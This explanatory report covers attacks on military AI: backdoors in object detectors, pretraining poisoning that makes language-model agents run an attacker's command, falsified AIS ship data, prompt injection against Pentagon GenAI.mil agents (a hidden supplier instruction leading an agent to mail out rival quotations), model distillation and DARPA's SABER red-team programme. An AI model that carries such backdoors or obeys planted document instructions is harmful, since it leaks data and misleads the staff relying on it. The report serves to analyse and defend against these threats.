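AutoDetect checks only pictures, so it can't find a backdoor in a pretrained model that an army downloads or buys. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to worry more about such models than about poisoned pictures.

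They first raised the share of poisoned data in earlier attacks, in some cases to 100 percent. This did little to improve attacks meant to make objects vanish, and the detectors lost much of their accuracy on clean images. In attacks meant to change an object's label, two of the four detectors still sometimes reported the correct label alongside the false one, so a tank mislabeled as a truck could still be identified.

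They then assumed that the attacker controls the training itself, as a contractor or the supplier of a pretrained model might. BadDet+ adds a penalty to the loss whenever the detector confidently recognises an object that carries the trigger, so the detector learns not to recognise such objects. On COCO, the detector missed 97 to 98 percent of the objects with a digital trigger, while its mean average precision on clean images fell by only one to six points.

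Physical triggers worked less well than digital ones. In photographs of real traffic signs with the trigger attached, 60 to 85 percent of the signs went undetected, depending on the detector, compared with 93 to 98 percent for digital triggers on similar pictures. Fine-tuning on 50 or 100 clean images did not reliably remove the backdoor, but an army would normally fine-tune on many more, which might remove it.

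A trigger can be an everyday object instead of a patch. *DETOUR* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to a mug, trained with pictures of the mug from several angles and at several sizes. A person checking the data would have little reason to question the mug, and an autoencoder trained on everyday photographs would probably reconstruct it well. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes research on detector backdoors as in its early stages, so an attack that needs to poison a fifth of the data today may need much less in a few years.

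### Why 250 documents can be enough for a language model

TNO's result seems to conflict with a study that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Scattered through the training data were documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 of these documents, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise.

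The larger models trained on far more clean text. Text length is counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a poisoned document had about 1,680 of them. The poisoned share of the training data was therefore

smallest model: 250 × 1,680 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035 percent

largest model: 250 × 1,680 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016 percent

The largest model needed no more than 250 poisoned documents, whereas it would have needed about 5,400 to match the smallest if success depended on the poisoned share of the training data. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, a hundredfold increase in clean data likewise made little difference.

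The poisoned shares in TNO's experiment look much less extreme as image counts. MilCivVeh has 1,456 images, so 20 percent is at most 291 images and 40 percent is at most 582. 250 poisoned images would make up 17 percent of MilCivVeh but only 0.08 percent of COCO. Much of the gap between the two studies comes from the difference in dataset size.

The number of poisoned images doesn't fully explain the success rate, though. TNO trained YOLOv10m on each of those 291 or fewer images 30 times, and the attack still succeeded at most 10 percent of the time. The original BadDet attack on YOLOv3, with 30 percent of the data poisoned, succeeded 75.7 percent of the time on VOC2007, which has only about 10,000 images, and 48.5 percent on COCO. The attack did worse on COCO despite far more poisoned images, although COCO also has more classes to confuse. Nobody has shown that a fixed number of images is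 enough to plant a backdoor in a detector.

The gibberish attack also succeeds with almost any nonsense, whereas the detector has to give a vehicle one particular wrong label. A trigger phrase reaches the language model exactly as the attacker wrote it, and normal text almost never contains it, so the clean data doesn't contradict what the model learns from the poisoned examples. TNO's patch was partly transparent and sat in a corner away from the vehicle. The tanks in the poisoned pictures looked just like those in the clean ones, so the detector received contradictory labels for the same kind of object.

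More complicated behaviour may require more poisoned data in language models too. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an attack that makes a model produce gibberish doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder behaviour of this kind, in which a model that operates a computer runs an attacker's command when it meets a trigger. They poisoned only the pretraining data, the web text from which a model first learns language, and kept all the later training clean. The poisoned documents stated the link between trigger and command as fact. When they poisoned 0.1 percent of the data, about 500,000 documents, the backdoor in their largest model survived the later training. It worked on 92.7 percent of prompts when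 the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5 percent when the trigger was a rare string planted in an unrelated task.

These rates count a prompt as a success if the model ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so the rate per attempt is lower. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish study, the rare string worked on only 1.4 percent of prompts, and that figure comes from a single training run. A small rate may still be enough for an attacker whose trigger reaches thousands of users.

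It isn't clear whether larger models are safer. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the attack's success rate with the file path rose from 13 percent in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 93 percent in one with 4 billion. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend for text planted in public online discussions to make models favour one answer over another. Later instruction training left about 40 percent of that shift in the smallest model but less than 15 percent in the two largest. Clean training may correct a general preference more easily than a rule about a trigger that the clean data never contains. Sensitivity to poisoning also changes during training, according to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), so results from small models may not hold for the much larger ones that armed forces buy.

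Those buyers can't inspect all the web text used to train a commercial model. Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, because the attack must end in a command whatever the trigger was.

### False data for a sound model

An opponent can also corrupt the data a system reads in operation, without touching its training. The model then works as designed but gives a wrong answer because its input is false. This matters for systems such as Maven, which combine many sources on one map. The IAPS policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that corrupt or outdated data can pass directly into decisions to use force, even with a person formally in control.

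Ship positions are easy to falsify. Most large ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which exists to prevent collisions. A ship can broadcast a false position, and a third party can insert a false track for a ship that is somewhere else. Software that reads the feed may then report a warship where there is none.

A false report does more damage when it seems to have independent support. Suppose an analyst's software puts the chance that a warship is in a certain bay at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. A report then arrives that is nine times as likely if the ship is there as if it isn't:

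after one report: 1/9 × 9 = 1, or a 50 percent chance

after a second, independent report: 1 × 9 = 9, or a 90 percent chance

If the second report is a news item based on the same fake broadcast, it adds no information and the chance should stay at 50 percent. Software that treats the two reports as independent will still show 90 percent. The calculation is correct, but the software lacks the information that both reports come from the same broadcast.

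Planted text can similarly mislead a language model that looks up documents before it answers. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an experiment called PoisonedRAG, in which five planted documents per question produced the attacker's answer more than 90 percent of the time. OODA Loop's commentary *Information Integrity Is a National Security Must* refers to reports that Russia is trying to contaminate the online material that AI systems read. Its examples of the harm, such as a security analyst misled by manipulated reporting, are explicitly hypothetical.

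Bresnick and Probasco argue in *The Data Is the Target* (November 2026) that AI analysis of large amounts of data makes data corruption possible as a military strategy, which could have profound consequences for civilian uses of data. They note that the United States, Russia, China and Israel are all adopting AI decision-support systems, and that Iran has reportedly used commercial models to find and target American bases. An opponent has more reason to falsify data when more decisions depend on software that reads it.

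The idea is older than these systems. According to Professional Mariner, James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, warned in 2015 that future cyberattacks might alter information instead of deleting it. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should covertly poison its adversaries' training data, which raises legal questions. It acknowledges that opponents could do the same to American surveillance, targeting and logistics models. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, proposes feeding inaccurate data to an enemy's sensing network so that its software no longer picks out an unusual patrol aircraft.

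People do falsify live data of military interest. Global Fishing Watch, which analyses ship tracks, found simulated positions for some vessels, including military ones. In 2021, AIS tracks placed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen in disputed waters off Sevastopol. According to the defence software company Systematic, harbour cameras proved that both were in port in Odessa, 180 miles away. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Under the Radar* recounts how the tanker Kingsway used false positions, along with new names, flags and paint, to evade sanctions on North Korea for more than four years.

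These cases support only part of Bresnick and Probasco's argument. They establish that false data can be convincing and can last for years, but in none of them is false data known to have entered an AI decision-support system and changed a military decision. A successful case might well stay secret, or the victim might never notice it. The Minab school strike, if officials have described it correctly, is evidence that a bad record can contribute to a lethal mistake, but nobody has suggested that an enemy planted that record.

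The civilian risk is easier to establish, because merchant ships rely on the same AIS broadcasts to avoid each other. If a navy broadcasts signals from many false warships in a strait to confuse an enemy's software, those warships also appear on the screens of tankers in the area.

The fake tracks off Sevastopol failed because somebody could compare them with images from a camera that was independent of the broadcast. A decision-support system could make some of these comparisons automatically if it recorded the source of each report and had a second sensor in the right place. Without that sensor, a person has to check, which uses some of the time the software saved.

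## Language models on Pentagon networks: hidden instructions and copied models

GenAI.mil is the website where Pentagon staff use commercial language models for unclassified work. It opened on 9 December 2025 with one model, a government version of Google's Gemini. That day a pop-up on office computers read "I want YOU to use AI" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote to the whole workforce that AI "should be your teammate" (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*).

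On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon's generative AI portal, GenAI.mil, added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Grok for Government, a version of the model from Elon Musk's AI company. OpenAI had announced ChatGPT's addition in February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), so the integration took more than six months. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Anthropic's Claude is missing because of a dispute over contract terms.

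All three models are allowed to handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Their authorisation, Impact Level 5, covers the security of the cloud service that stores and processes the data. ChatGPT Mil keeps users' data inside that service, and OpenAI doesn't train its models on it. A Department of War release lists the intended uses as planning, policy, logistics and administration. Typical tasks include filling in travel forms, writing job descriptions and researching suppliers.

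### Users and hours saved

The number of users has grown quickly, but officials have given inconsistent figures. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI every day, up from 80,000 AI users in December (DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026)). In September, another official said that a total of 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil and about half a million used it nearly every day (Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). The same week, the headline of Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gave a weekly figure larger than that total. Either the total was out of date or the officials were counting different things.

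The number of prompts suggests that most people use the platform lightly. In June the Department of War reported that 1.6 million people had sent "tens of millions" of prompts in six months. Even 90 million would average only 56 per person, or about two a week, though many people joined partway through. If 1.5 million people had used it every working day, they would have sent at least about 30 million prompts a month.

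No official appears to have measured the time saved. Michael's best-known example is an annual report to Congress that would take 200 hours of staff time without AI and five with it. This was an illustration of what an employee might do, and he didn't name a report that anyone had timed. He also didn't say whether the five hours included checking the draft.

Even if his figures were right for every report, the saving would be small for an organisation of this size. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, cites an official count of about 1,400 required reports in 2020. Saving 195 hours on each would free

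1,400 × 195 = 273,000 hours

or about 150 people working full time, out of more than three million. Small savings on routine work could matter far more. If half a million regular users each saved ten minutes a day, the total would equal the working time of more than 10,000 people. But those ten minutes are a guess, and people may spend them correcting the model's mistakes. Rogelberg also relays an analysis of private companies in which AI saved workers up to an hour a day while productivity rose modestly or not at all. The analysts blamed low adoption.

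Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said there wouldn't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). He compared the task to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with computers. His point is fair for the platform as a whole, but the Pentagon could still measure the gains on a single task. It could have similar teams write the same kind of report, give the model to only half of them, and count hours and errors until a supervisor accepts the result.

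Glassman's own evidence was one report, which a short-staffed team finished in about a week and called its best in five years. The team was judging its own work, and he didn't identify the report. He also said the Pentagon had lost "some really, really good people" through a resignation programme. The platform may therefore be replacing some of those people rather than adding to what the old workforce could do, and fewer experienced people remain to check its output.

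Outsiders can't easily fill in the missing evidence. Other federal agencies must submit an inventory of their AI uses, but the Pentagon is exempt, according to a report on generative AI by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

### Instructions hidden in ordinary documents

A language model reads a single stream of text, which usually starts with the operator's standing rules, followed by the user's request and any documents or web pages that the software has fetched. Markers separate these parts, and developers train models to give the operator and user priority over text inside a document. But the model learns this priority from examples and has no separate mechanism for deciding which sentences count as orders, so it can fail to apply the priority when the wording is unlike anything in its training.

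Programmers have largely solved a similar problem in databases. A program can send the database a command and a customer's name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command. This doesn't work for a language model, because it has to interpret the sentences in the document, and some of them may be instructions the user wants it to follow, such as notes on how to complete a form.

In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made the same comparison with databases and warned that prompt injection might never be completely preventable. It advised designers to limit the harm a model can do when an injection succeeds.

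GenAI.mil brings in outside text by design. The Department of War's launch release says that Gemini retrieves documents and uses Google Search, and that this "dramatically" reduces invented answers. Retrieval probably does help, but any web page Gemini reads can also contain instructions planted by a stranger.

Suppose a supply clerk asks a model to compare three quotations for office chairs. One supplier has hidden an instruction in its file, in white letters on a white background, for any AI reader to favour its chairs. If the model follows it, the clerk receives a slanted comparison. The clerk can still notice the problem by looking at the prices, but asking another model would be a weaker check because it would read the same instruction. Lopez's article suggests that users can get a "first, second and third opinion" from the platform's three models, but those opinions aren't independent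 if one hidden instruction can influence all of them.

The clerk might instead use an agent, a language model connected to tools, that can search a shared mailbox and send messages. The hidden sentence could be an instruction to send the supplier its competitors' quotations. If the model made the same mistake as before, the agent would use its tools to find the two files, attach them to a message and send them to the supplier, perhaps before the clerk had read anything.

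The agent can leak the files only if it can read the supplier's document, access the other quotations and send messages outside the office. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the leak but also makes the agent less useful. The clerk could instead approve each message. At 30 seconds a message, 100 messages would take 50 minutes, much of the time the agent was supposed to save. After several weeks of harmless messages, automation bias might lead the clerk to approve them without checking.

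### How often an injection works

Training against known injections lowers an attack's success rate, and so do filters that scan documents before the model reads them. But an attacker can rewrite the hidden text until it passes, so a low rate for one attempt may give false comfort. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

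1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

or 63 percent. Sending the same sentence 100 times would give the attacker much less, because a model that ignores it once will probably ignore it again. Varying the wording makes the attempts more independent. A useful test therefore has to state how many attempts the attackers had, whether they could adapt, and which tools the model could use.

The Pentagon's releases on ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government include no results from tests of whether the models follow hidden instructions. The systems' Impact Level 5 accreditation doesn't show that they resist such instructions, since a well-protected cloud can still host a model that follows them.

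Glassman said in April that staff had built 100,000 agents in two weeks, and by June the Pentagon counted hundreds of thousands. Many may be little more than saved instructions for a repeated task. If so, an injection could spoil a document but not send or delete one. The published counts don't separate these simple agents from those that can access mailboxes, purchasing or files.

An Army Cyber Command task force has "mapped out" an entire team of agents to protect networks, including network analysts, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Human teams of this kind are scarce, so the possible gain is large. But an agent that investigates an intrusion has to read files and logs that the intruder may have written, which makes it an obvious target for hidden instructions. Letting the agent shut off computers would speed up the defence,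 but it would also let the agent do more damage if it followed those instructions.

Cost may limit the number of agents before security does. Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, said at the conference Harper covered that computing capacity "scares me" and that the Pentagon should match the size of each model to its job.

### Secret networks and an AI classifier

James Mazol, the official who gave the September user figures, said the Pentagon would also put leading models on its secret and top-secret networks. Classified work runs in a specialised cloud that has no connection to other systems. This makes the chair supplier's theft much harder, because a deceived agent has no direct way to send a file to an outsider. But an intercepted message or a captured document could still contain a planted sentence that distorts the summary an analyst reads.

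AI may soon help decide what information is secret. On 5 October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial, within six months, of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), which the Air Force developed. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the Pentagon's single reference for original classification decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). These decisions establish that a type of information needs protection and at what level. Until now, only specially designated officials have made them.

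An Air Force notice from August describes hundreds of these officials working with outdated software, making many errors and often classifying too much. There is also a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages, which would take one person about 1,300 working years at one minute per page.

If ACME gave too low a classification to one page in 1,000, it would leave 140,000 pages of the backlog with too little protection. Whether that would be worse than the present system depends on how often people make the same mistake. The notice refers to "high error rates" but gives no number. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expects that most of the information isn't sensitive enough for an error to matter much. Checking pages one at a time would miss a risk he warns about, that an opponent could piece together a secret from many documents that are harmless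 on their own.

The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which models ACME uses. If ACME relies on a language model, someone could try to lower a document's classification by planting a sentence in it. The trial should therefore include documents that testers have altered this way, as well as ordinary ones.

### Whether the rollout is reckless

Michael Aaron Cody argues in *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026) that the main danger is habit. More users mean more passwords, stored projects and software connections for an enemy to probe. A conversational tool also encourages people to share more than they should. Cody cites research in which users often disclosed more to conversational software than to people or questionnaires, and notes that military enthusiasts have posted restricted documents on a video game's forum to win arguments. He doesn't think training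 can solve this.

His essay documents no breach through GenAI.mil, and he acknowledges that no catastrophic one has happened. The game forum was public, whereas text pasted into GenAI.mil stays on an accredited system. Blocking the tool might be worse if staff then pasted the same text into a public chatbot. His argument about accumulated data is stronger, because a stolen account could expose months of stored projects without any attack on the model.

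Michael answers such worries by saying there is "risk in everything". He compares GenAI.mil to a web browser, which employees can also misuse and which the Pentagon governs with policies. That comparison works for careless or forbidden use but not for prompt injection, where the harmful instruction comes from somebody else and the employee may follow every policy. Training has also lagged behind access. When he spoke, 50,000 people had signed up for training, about 3 percent of the users he claimed, and there was a waiting list.

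In *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, Jonathan Panter and a colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argue that some vendors promise too much, for example by marketing models as immediate replacements for intelligence analysts. They also argue that some safety researchers have raised undue alarm with studies in which unmodified models escalated simulated crises, sometimes to nuclear war. In Panter and his colleague's own tests, telling the model to be cautious or to consider de-escalation significantly reduced such outputs.

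Their result supports general caution about testing a model in a form that nobody would deploy. It doesn't carry over to prompt injection, because an attacker adapts to the new instruction, unlike a simulated crisis. They recommend independent technical evaluation and a gradual, carefully assessed introduction, whereas the Pentagon offered GenAI.mil to everyone on the first day. Its office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

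The danger today probably depends on how staff use the platform. Those who think the alarm is overstated have the stronger argument when a person asks for a draft and reads it. But good intentions and a written policy aren't enough to make an agent safe if it reads outside documents and can act on them, and the Pentagon has published little to reassure outsiders.

### Copying a model through its answers

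An opponent who can't reach GenAI.mil can still study its models, because the public can use close relatives of them. That makes model extraction, or distillation, possible. The copy, called the student, trains on the answers of the original model, the teacher, after the copier has discarded the bad ones. For each answer, the training program lowers this loss:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

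Here pᵢ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's i-th token after seeing the question and the earlier tokens. A token with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, but only 0.22 if training raises its probability to 0.8. After enough examples, the student tends to answer as the teacher would.

The student improves most on the kinds of questions the copier asked. It doesn't receive the teacher's weights, facts that never appeared in the answers, or the documents and tools an office has connected to the teacher. It also needs considerable ability before it can learn from good answers.

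In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (June 2026), Elbaum writes that Stanford researchers distilled Meta's model Llama for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Llama itself. But in that project, called Alpaca, the researchers distilled an OpenAI model and used Llama as the starting point for the student. The $600 paid for about 52,000 answers from the OpenAI model and a short round of further training. Distillation was still remarkably cheap, but it depended on the training for which Meta had already spent $82,000.

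Copiers have since worked on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which could look like a busy customer's normal use. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much they improved the copies.

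A close copy also helps an attacker prepare prompt injections. The attacker can test thousands of hidden sentences on it without alerting the original's owner, and can use the copy's weights to calculate which words to change. The most effective sentences may also work on the real target. How well this would work against GenAI.mil is unknown, since its models may run with different instructions, filters and tools from the public versions.

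### Whether the American advantage leaks away

Elbaum notes that the Pentagon relies on models from commercial companies. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to keep rivals from training equally good models. Distillation weakens those restrictions because the student model needs less data and computing power. On the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes, the gap between the best American and Chinese models narrowed from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent in the 2026 edition of Stanford's *AI Index*. Elbaum concludes that rivals can erode the Pentagon's advantage without breaking into any of its systems.

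The narrowing gap is consistent with Elbaum's argument but doesn't establish that distillation caused it. Chinese companies have capable engineers, their own research and many chips, and Elbaum doesn't separate the effects of these from the effect of distillation. Votes on a public leaderboard also don't measure how well a model plans deliveries or reads a damaged radar log.

He acknowledges that a good model is only a "necessary condition" and that armed forces must also integrate, test and deploy it. Maven's history suggests this qualification may matter more than he allows. Much of the time Maven saved came from putting scattered data on one map. A copied language model wouldn't give a foreign army that data, the links to its guns or staff who had practised with the system. China can't get these by querying a chatbot, though it can build them all itself.

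He wants Pentagon liaison officers inside AI companies to identify breakthroughs early, followed by a period of exclusive military use. During that period, the military would adapt the new model using fresh operational data and automated safety checks. This could preserve a lead for some months, but distillation could begin as soon as the model was released publicly. The delay would also cost the companies revenue. The proposal for faster adaptation seems more durable because its benefits don't depend on keeping the underlying model secret.

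### Iran and commercial AI

A weaker country can benefit from a model without copying it, as Iran's reported use of commercial models to find and target American bases suggests. The locations of large bases are well known, so the useful information is what is currently on them. An officer with few analysts could use AI to sort satellite pictures, translate online posts and combine ship and flight tracks, work that once required a much larger intelligence staff.

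Public evidence supports this general picture better than the specific claim. Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, judges in *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) that AI "almost certainly" enhanced Iran's targeting and surveillance. But it finds no fundamental change in Iran's strategy and describes AI in Iranian cyber operations as a way to do familiar things faster.

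APT42, a hacking group linked to Iran, also used Google's model to study how to jam American F-35 fighters, according to the Financial Times' *How Iran’s military harnesses ChatGPT*. The newspaper analysed about 300 articles from Iranian military journals and found research on using AI for drone guidance, underwater targeting and faster command decisions. Neither the question about jamming nor the articles show that Iran has a working system.

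Iran could also buy or read somebody else's analysis. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026) reports that in the first weeks of the war, posts on Western and Chinese social media described equipment at American bases and the movements of aircraft carriers. One of the companies involved, MizarVision in Hangzhou, uses AI to catalogue activity at the bases from Western and Chinese data, according to the Daily Herald. Iran could plausibly follow American forces with commercial help, but the posts don't show whether Iran used them to choose a target.

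Stassis (2026) reports in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that Michael has said AI companies must be careful about the "weaponization potential" of their models. A company can watch for suspicious questions and close the user's account, but only on its own service. An executive of a data-protection company told Fortune (2026) that Iran could download open-weight models such as Llama or DeepSeek, run them offline and remove their restrictions. This would also be safer for Iran than asking an American company's chatbot, since the questions could reveal which base Iran was interested in.

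## DARPA's SABER programme: attacking military AI in order to test it

Outsiders don't know how well attacks on military AI would work in battle, and the armed forces may not know either. In March 2025 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, invited companies to help it investigate. Its programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), pays for a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses. The team's targets are a self-driving ground vehicle and a drone.

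DARPA's web page for the programme, *SABER*, states that nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings, and that there is only a "limited ability" to check deployed systems for such weaknesses. Earlier statements were blunter. The first notice to companies, which SAM Daily (2025) carried, referred to "no known reported ecosystem" for this work. Bastian (2025), the Army officer who manages the programme, wrote in the briefing slides *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that operational red-teaming of AI "does not exist".

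The milder wording is probably closer to the truth, because some guidance already existed in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which dates from the month before Bastian's briefing. But the guidebook covers developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system. Operational testing puts the system into realistic conditions of use, with somebody playing the enemy. Bastian's chart for AI security had only three early steps, two of which began with the word "conceptualize", while the Pentagon's sequence for ordinary cybersecurity has six phases, ending with a full mock attack.

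An earlier DARPA programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), presented in February 2019, aimed to develop defences against broad categories of attack instead of one known attack at a time (DARPA, 2019). According to DARPA's *GARD*, the programme produced public tools such as Armory, a platform for testing defences, and APRICOT, a dataset for studying printed patches. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA gave some of the tools to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office before the project wound down. A DARPA official called GARD's defences state-of-the-art but gave no figures. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) had found that defences designed for known attacks were not effective against novel ones. GARD made defences easier to test, but there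 is no public evidence that it solved this problem.

### Eight places to attack

Bastian told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". His diagram follows data from the sensors through storage and training to the model in use, and marks eight places where an enemy could interfere. For a drone that detects vehicles, they might look like this:

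1. **The scene during data collection.** If developers retrain the detector on the drone's recordings, an enemy can arrange what the drone films.
2. **The sensors.** A bright light could blind the camera, or a radio signal could produce false radar echoes.
3. **The link from the sensors to the database.** An enemy could alter recordings on the way.
4. **The database.** An intruder could add poisoned images or change labels, as in the TNO experiment.
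5. **The model.** An intruder could change the weights before engineers load the model onto the drone.
6. **The feed to the running model.** The model is sound, but it receives corrupted or delayed pictures in flight.
7. **The running model's responses.** By probing the model, an enemy could learn how it works or reconstruct some of its training data.
8. **The scene during use.** An enemy could display an adversarial patch or the trigger for a backdoor.

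An enemy who poisons the scene or the database gains nothing until the developers retrain the model on the corrupted data. DARPA plans to include a working retraining system in its exercises. When one company asked whether the vehicle's developers would definitely train on data the red team had poisoned, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) replied that there were "no guarantees necessarily". This makes the test more realistic, since a real enemy wouldn't know whether the developers would train on its poisoned data.

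### Why the red team combines its methods

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the formal request for proposals, states that earlier work mostly ignored how an enemy would obtain a model's weights and deliver the attack.

SABER's red team combines physical, adversarial-AI, cyber and electronic methods. In one possible attack on a drone, hackers copy the weights of the drone's detector from a server, and a machine learning specialist uses them to compute a pattern that fools the detector. Another team member prints the pattern on matte material and places it on the drone's route. Jamming then cuts the radio link so that no pilot can correct the drone's mistake. DARPA calls such a sequence an "AI kill chain".

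Testing each step separately can give a misleading answer. Suppose a pattern works 60 percent of the time if the attackers have the weights and 10 percent if they don't, and that they manage to steal the weights in half of their attempts. The overall success rate is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

or 35 percent. A laboratory test would report 60 or 10 percent, depending on what the researchers assumed about access, and neither figure would describe this enemy.

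The number of sensors is another reason to combine attack methods. The ground vehicle will probably carry ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), so a printed pattern alone is unlikely to be enough.

In the exercises, DARPA will give the red team no passwords, weights or hidden entry points in advance. According to the FAQ, the trials will compare several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", which presumably means the attackers can't query the model. This comparison could be one of SABER's most useful results, because it may show how well secrecy protects a specialised military model.

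The red team must attack the vehicle through its AI. The team may change what the vehicle perceives to make it steer badly, but may not take over the steering directly. Without this rule, the exercise could turn into an ordinary hacking test. But a real enemy would use whichever route was easier, and the National Academies committee thought that conventional software and network threats frequently outweigh the new ones. Even a thorough SABER trial would therefore cover only part of the vehicle's exposure.

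### A ground vehicle and a drone

In the first exercise, an autonomous vehicle has to cross rough terrain to reach a destination. The vehicle apparently comes from RACER, DARPA's off-road driving programme, because a company mentioned RACER when asking about the sensors and DARPA's answer didn't correct it. DARPA has since completed RACER's eighth and final experiment, at Fort Irwin in California. The vehicle's developers want a high average speed, and the red team tries to lower it by interfering with the vehicle's perception. It might, for example, make the vehicle mistake tall grass for a wall.

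In the second exercise, a drone with ordinary and possibly thermal cameras must complete a reconnaissance or strike mission without direct human control. The measure is the share of missions it completes. Ukrainian drones face a similar problem when jamming cuts their link to their operators, although DARPA's drone has rotors and the Hornet has fixed wings.

Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of at least a week each, at the end of months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline. In the other three, it uses what DARPA's contractors have developed.

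Bastian plans to test the vehicle in increasingly difficult surroundings. If it drives more slowly in month nine, the terrain could be the cause, so the testers need to measure its speed on the same course with and without the attack. They also need enough runs. If the drone completes 18 of 20 missions normally and 12 of 20 under attack, its success rate has dropped by 30 percentage points, but with so few missions the margin of error is about 25 points either way.

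The choice of test systems limits what DARPA can learn about others. Bastian chose a vehicle and a drone, which differ in viewpoint, lighting, sensors, movement and the directions from which an attack can reach them. He infers that methods that work on both should also apply to new battlefield systems. That is reasonable for an attack that succeeds against both. But if an attack stops the vehicle and fails against the drone, two systems are too few to establish which of the five differences mattered.

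DARPA had expected to start in November 2025, but the first contracts began on 1 February 2026. Lockheed Martin's contract is worth up to $4,699,075 over two years, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), which records 51 bids. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists a $3,888,370 award to BAE Systems. In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract to lead work on physical attacks. The three contracts total about $12.6 million. Military and Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) has a misleading headline, because DARPA told bidders that SABER "is not interested in defense". The red team will share what it learns with the systems' developers, but the programme does not include repairing the weaknesses.

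If the schedule is counted from February, the first exercise should run from June 2026 to February 2027, and three of its four experiments should have taken place by the end of November. DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results. It may never publish them in full, since much of the work is secret and contractors need the agency's approval to publish anything.

### How DARPA scores the red team

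DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness with one number:

R = 1/(a·P + b·T + c·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. If a vehicle normally averages 20 kilometres an hour and the attack slows it to 12, P is 0.6. T is the time the attack takes and C is its cost, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights a, b and c, which sum to one, set how much P, T and C each matter. Since the red team wants P, T and C to be low, a better attack has a higher R.

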